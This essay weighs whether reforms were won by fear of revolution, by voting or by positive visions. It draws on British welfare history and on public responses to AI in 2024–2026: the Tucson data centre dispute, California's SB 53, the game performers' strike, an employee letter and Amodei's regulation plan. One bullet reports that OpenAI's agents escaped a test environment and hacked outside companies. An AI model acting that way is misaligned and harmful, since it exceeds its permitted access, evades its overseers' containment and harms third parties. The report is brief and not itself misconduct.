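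Acemoglu and Robinson could reply that the threat of revolution had come earlier. They argue that unrest forced Parliament to give many working-class men the vote in 1867 and 1884, and that these voters later won the reforms. They can also point to schooling, since about 40 percent of English ten-year-olds were in school in 1870 and all of them were by 1900. But if a riot in 1866 can count as the cause of a pension in 1908, almost any reform will fit the theory. People also had to build parties and win elections in between. Acemoglu and Robinson also compare British taxes in 1867, when they were 8 percent of national product, with those in 1927, when they were 19 percent. That period includes the First World War, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the vote from that of the war.

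Lindert's figures are stronger evidence that the vote raised social spending than that war did. Spending grew as more people could vote, populations aged and incomes rose. In 1910 even the leading countries spent only a percent or two of national income on benefits such as pensions and poor relief. In a typical rich country, social spending roughly doubled as a share of the economy between 1960 and 1980, well after the Second World War. Fear of communism may still have encouraged governments to spend more during those years.

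The claim that it took wars and revolutions is therefore too strong. It holds best for very high taxes on the rich, which followed mass war. Fear of revolution helped to extend the vote in Britain and shorten working hours in Norway, but neither country had a revolution at the time. Wages rose and some of the early welfare laws were passed without war or revolution, and American car workers later won their contracts through strikes. More often, someone was able to punish those who refused these laws and contracts, and voters could do that at an election as effectively as a mob could.

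### Whether the threat needed a vision

In Rasmussen and Knutsen's theory, revolutionaries get some of their power from their vision. They argue that rulers take a threat seriously only if the opposition is strong enough to act, believes in revolution and has made both known. Strikers who wanted only higher pay would have frightened rulers less than strikers who wanted to take over the factories. The Bolsheviks' vision of a workers' state therefore helped to win an eight-hour day in Norway, even though Norway never became a workers' state.

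Norwegian employers conceded shorter hours because they feared the society that the radicals wanted. The radicals' positive vision may also have won them recruits, but its effect on policy depended partly on how much it alarmed their opponents.

Reformers had more modest visions of the future. In 1838 the Chartists asked for six changes to elections, including a vote for every man and a secret ballot. Parliament rejected their petitions three times, although more than three million people were said to have signed the second. Five of the six demands eventually became law, most of them long after the movement had collapsed.

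Britain's best-known vision of a fairer society appeared during the Second World War. In December 1942 the economist William Beveridge published a government report that proposed insurance against poverty from birth to death, and the public bought more than 600,000 copies. Winston Churchill's government was reluctant to commit to the plan. The Labour Party promised to carry it out, won the 1945 election by a landslide and passed the main insurance law in 1946.

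The war deserves some of the credit, because it had made people more willing to share risks and had accustomed them to high taxes. But the United States had created Social Security in 1935 and New Zealand had passed an even broader law in 1938, both in peacetime. Beveridge also built on the insurance scheme of 1911, which already covered millions of workers. His report gave voters a definite plan to demand, and at the election they could choose a government that had promised to carry it out.

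## What has moved people to act on AI, 2024 to 2026

American voters in the midterm elections of November 2026 sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI", according to an expert quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). They were expressing a complaint, whereas British voters in 1945 had Beveridge's plan to vote for. The Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill on AI. People also voted on many other issues, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI mattered to them.

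### More use, less enthusiasm

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that more people were negative about AI than positive in all of them. The wording of a poll does affect how negative Americans look. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37 percent took it, which left few people who were mainly excited. Gallup found 9 percent with a positive view.

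Greater familiarity with AI has not made people like it more. Americans were using it more than ever in June (Landymore, 2026, *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*). Young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves (McClain, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*), and they were increasingly concerned that it will take jobs (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Pew surveyed another 5,273 adults in October. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more of them than before worried that AI was moving too fast, and that young adults accounted for much of a rise in concern about the environment and schools. These worries are much closer to everyday life than the machine uprisings the Budapest students had seen in films.

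People outside the United States are generally less worried about AI. In the typical country in Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 34 percent of people were more concerned than excited and 16 percent were more excited than concerned. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with only 16 percent of South Koreans. In a 2026 survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them, and concern was especially widespread in rich countries (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

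Many people want AI to be regulated, but few have marched for it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), an Australian-led survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 70 percent thought AI needed regulation. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep safety and data rules even if they slowed AI development.

### Whether breakthroughs change minds

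Americans became more negative about AI in 2026, even though it made major advances in mathematics and science that year. This suggests that impressive results don't win people over, but the evidence is limited. Some of the most famous proofs came in November, after Pew's October survey, and nobody seems to have polled the same people before and after a particular breakthrough. A proof also gives most people nothing they can use, and may even alarm them by showing how quickly machines are overtaking experts.

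Medicine is a fairer test, because everyone expects to be a patient. In June, Pew surveyed 3,488 American adults and found that 60 percent were uncomfortable with AI being used for things like diagnosis and treatment, while 30 percent were comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 2026). About half expected it to damage relations between patients and doctors, and about three in ten thought it could make care easier to get. Young adults had become more pessimistic since 2022 about AI's effect on patients' health.

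Their answers depended heavily on the task. Of the tasks surveyed, people were most open to AI translating for patients, either alone or with a human checking it, and least open to AI deciding insurance claims. The invented vision of hospital interpreting would therefore probably start with more goodwill than most. People may like a use of AI without liking the industry that supplies it, and they may be right to judge the two separately.

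### Water in Tucson

In 2025 a developer wanted to build a data centre called Project Blue on 290 acres outside Tucson, Arizona. Its backers offered a hopeful picture of about 3,000 construction jobs, 180 permanent jobs and new tax revenue. They also said the project would put back more water than it took.

Residents formed the No Desert Data Center Coalition and packed public meetings. They objected to the water and electricity the data centre would use in a hot, dry city. They also objected to the secrecy, because officials had signed agreements not to name the company that would use the site. Local journalists then identified it as Amazon. The coalition organised around a grievance, so its members could oppose the project together without agreeing on what AI should do for the world.

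The residents had leverage because the developer needed the city to annex the land and supply it with water. On 6 August 2025 the city council, whose members the residents could vote out, unanimously refused. The developer then switched to air cooling, which uses far less water, and pursued the project without the city. In December state regulators, who answer to voters across Arizona, approved its electricity deal. The residents had won the council vote and changed how the project would use water, but they had not stopped it.

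Carl Pope's argument about the burning river in Cleveland fits this case well. People could see what they stood to lose and knew whom to blame. The developer's vision also did not persuade people who thought they would pay for it.

### One hope, two bills

California is a better comparison because its legislature passed two bills by the same sponsor on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful models. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Several of the largest AI companies opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

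Exactly a year later he signed the second, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is not much for a company with billions in revenue.

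Both bills appealed mainly to fear, but they opened with praise for what AI could do for medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science. That passage was nearly identical in the two bills, so it can't explain why one failed and the other became law. The second bill required less. Between the two bills, an expert group appointed by Newsom had recommended more transparency, and Anthropic endorsed the second one. As with the Inflation Reduction Act, politicians got the law passed partly by dropping what the industry disliked most.

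### Voices for hire

American video game performers won AI protections by going on strike. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, began the strike on 26 July 2024. Studios can record an actor's voice or movements and use software to generate new performances from them, so one day's recording could replace many later days of work. The union said employers had refused to commit, in "clear and enforceable language", to protecting every performer.

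The union appealed mainly to performers' rights to consent and pay. It also offered a modest picture of the future, in which studios could still use digital replicas, but only on terms the performers had accepted. The union let members work for companies that signed temporary agreements with these protections. This kept some performers in work and showed the larger companies that a studio could operate under the terms.

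The union suspended the strike in June 2025, and 95 percent of those voting approved the contract in July. The contract requires companies to get consent and disclose how they will use a replica. Performers can also withdraw consent for new material during a strike, so a company can't replace them with replicas of their voices. That clause protects the union's leverage as well as its members' income.

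The performers were in a strong position because game companies still needed them. A company that could do without human voices altogether would have had much less reason to settle.

### Letters from inside the companies

Workers who build AI have a different kind of leverage because companies compete to hire them. On 28 July 2026, a group of them published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324.

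*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the workers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People with quite different forecasts can sign such a request.

Alarming events came first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several:

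- On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.
- On 4 June the company called for a coordinated way to pause development, and disclosed that its Claude models now wrote more than 80 percent of its code.
- On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

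The letter came a week after the last of these incidents. That timing doesn't prove they prompted it, especially as organisers need time to collect a thousand names, but it is hard to find a new hopeful vision that might have prompted it instead. OpenAI's endorsement, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did express some hope. It began with AI that "benefits everyone" before saying that the world might have to pace its progress.

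The signatories included senior executives, among them Amodei, so the letter wasn't a revolt against management, and nobody threatened to stop work. In September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. The letter may have helped produce the accord, but so may company leaders' appeals that month.

An earlier letter in 2026 came closer to confronting employers. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, after the Pentagon had penalised Anthropic for refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes its central declaration, "We Will Not Be Divided". This appeal to solidarity addresses the free-rider problem. A company that holds out alone loses the contract to a rival, so the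 signatories wanted the rivals to hold out together.

### The Manchester Compact

Governments face a similar problem with one another. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement he called the Manchester Compact. Britain will promote the agreement when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check the developers' work. The public should be able to trust that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

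Burnham spoke hopefully of better healthcare, good jobs and growth, then warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction. Fear seems to have made the issue urgent. He had just spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the risks, and the government was investigating an attack on its welfare department that it suspected AI had made possible.

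The G20 presidency gives Britain influence over the agenda, but no power to make the United States or China agree. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, although members of parliament have pressed for stronger oversight at home. A domestic law is the only part of the plan that Burnham's government could enforce, so delaying it is a real drawback.

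### Comparing the campaigns

| Episode | Main appeal | Source of leverage | What it had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson data centre, 2025 | Grievance over water, power and secrecy | The developer needed the city's water, and residents elect the council | Refusal by the city, and a design that uses less water |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Fear of catastrophe, some hope | A state where many AI companies are based, but companies could lobby against stricter rules | Compulsory disclosure, with small fines |
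| Video game strike, 2024–25 | Rights to consent and pay | Studios needed the performers | An enforceable contract |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Fear of losing control | Workers who are hard to replace, though they made no threat | Endorsement by companies, but no law |
| Manchester Compact, 2026 | Fear and hope together | The G20 agenda | Nothing binding so far |

The people who won something enforceable had water, a signature or a voice that the other side needed. None of the five campaigns depended on a detailed positive vision, although the performers had a clear idea of what a fair contract would contain.

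But five cases chosen because they are well known can't show how often any appeal works. Many towns have presumably objected to a data centre without attracting outside attention. Nobody ran a second Tucson campaign with a better vision, so there is nothing to compare the first with. The compact was days old in early December 2026, which is too soon to call it a failure. It is also a government's proposal rather than public action, and an employees' letter is an unusual kind of public action. Neither shows what would get ordinary people to a meeting.

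### Whose future is on offer

Company leaders still supply the most ambitious visions, but they have become poor messengers. Lawmakers and White House officials increasingly see them as a political liability, according to Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*. The leaders' message has also become more complicated, with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposing shared limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, might be beyond human control.

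Public-interest groups have tried to write different visions. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where people from several fields imagined good futures and then worked out what would have to happen to reach them. The workshop was about openness, which can mean publishing a model's code, training data or weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

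The participants agreed on broad aims more easily than on actions. Smith and colleagues identified four disagreements: whether openness is good in itself or only as a means to something else, whether developers should release more or make sure more people can use what they release, whether openness should be compulsory or depend on the circumstances, and whether openness is enough without rules on how people use the models. A hospital could download an open interpreting model and still lack the computers to run it, or find that the training data included conversations patients never agreed to share.

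Disagreements like these are useful because they turn an attractive word into choices that people can argue about and vote on, which company visions rarely do. Smith and colleagues also look closely at who decides what counts as open, because a company can advertise an "open" model while withholding what outsiders would need to check it.

The workshop has the same weakness as the exercises that Vicsek and Pinter described. The paper's 23 authors come mostly from universities and non-profit organisations, and their vision has no obvious group ready to strike, sue or vote for it. Supporters of openness also want different things. Willison recounts that a separate July 2026 letter defended open models as part of a long tradition of improving on earlier technology, and that Anthropic warned in reply that models could fall into the wrong hands.

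### When a visionary asks for rules

Amodei's essays are a useful test of both sides of the argument because he has promoted a hopeful vision and now wants binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits try to rouse. The comparison suits this question because the hobbits try to rouse him by showing him a harm, an army cutting down his forest.

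Amodei (2026) opens *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with hope. He recalls becoming a biologist to look for treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and says AI's benefits will be at least as great as he once imagined. He then describes Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy, in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to attract staff. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. This is a kind of countervailing power that works through the job market, much as workers put pressure on Ford by quitting.

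Amodei evidently doesn't think it is enough. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how quickly AI can be used to build its successors, and pacing of the most advanced models. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that one limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. The government could also block training or releases. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead.

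He writes, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Critics of positive visions have long said much the same about industry.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its biggest companies. He argues that fixed costs burden smaller companies more. If an audit cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, while a company with $20 million would spend half. The smaller company might close, leaving the larger one with less competition.

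This is a serious objection with some historical support, since some railroad managers welcomed federal rules that promised to end price wars. But lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An exemption also has a drawback, because VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models, too, which anyone can download and alter. The waiting period is also harder to explain as capture, because it would hold back the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

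*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather hold companies accountable through product liability than make them seek approval. They would then pay for harm after it occurred, as American railroads had to after 1908. The European Union's new strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability works well when a victim can prove what happened, but it is a weak restraint on a disaster too large for any company to pay for. Sacks thinks fears of such a disaster are overblown, and told CBS News that they were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

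Some on the left are also suspicious of Amodei's motives but want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argued that Trump was foolish to think no rules were needed, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to design them. I find this more persuasive than accepting the proposals because Amodei sounds sincere or rejecting them because his company might gain.

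Amodei's plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Eleven weeks after his first appeal in September, Congress had passed no new law. Amodei had a famous vision, a large company and the support of several rivals, but he had no way to make refusal politically damaging for politicians. Unhappy voters might be able to do that, but it isn't clear that they have been demanding his five principles.

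### Another industrial revolution

Pope Leo XIV compared AI to industrialisation within days of his election. On 10 May 2025 he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) addressed the condition of workers in the first great industrial revolution. He said the Church now had to respond to "another industrial revolution" and to the challenges AI posed to human dignity, justice and labour.

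Leo XIII offered both a vision and a source of power. He imagined employers and workers cooperating, and rejected socialism, which was winning over many of the workers he hoped to keep in the Church. But rather than rely on employers' goodwill, he said wages should be enough to support a thrifty worker, governments should protect the poor, and workers had a right to form associations.

Catholics used the encyclical for decades to justify unions and labour laws. John Ryan, an American priest, developed its teaching on wages in *A Living Wage* (1906) and helped to draft Minnesota's minimum wage law of 1913. Unions and factory laws were much older than the encyclical, so it didn't cause these changes by itself. But it gave believers a reason to support unions and labour laws that did not depend on their own pay. A vision can help with the free-rider problem in the same way.

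The comparison may not hold for workers' bargaining power. Leo XIII could tell workers to organise because factories needed them. If AI can eventually do most jobs, as Amodei expects, a strike will cost employers much less, and the right to form a union will give workers less power. People would then have to rely more on the kinds of leverage Tucson's residents had, a vote and control over something the company still needed.
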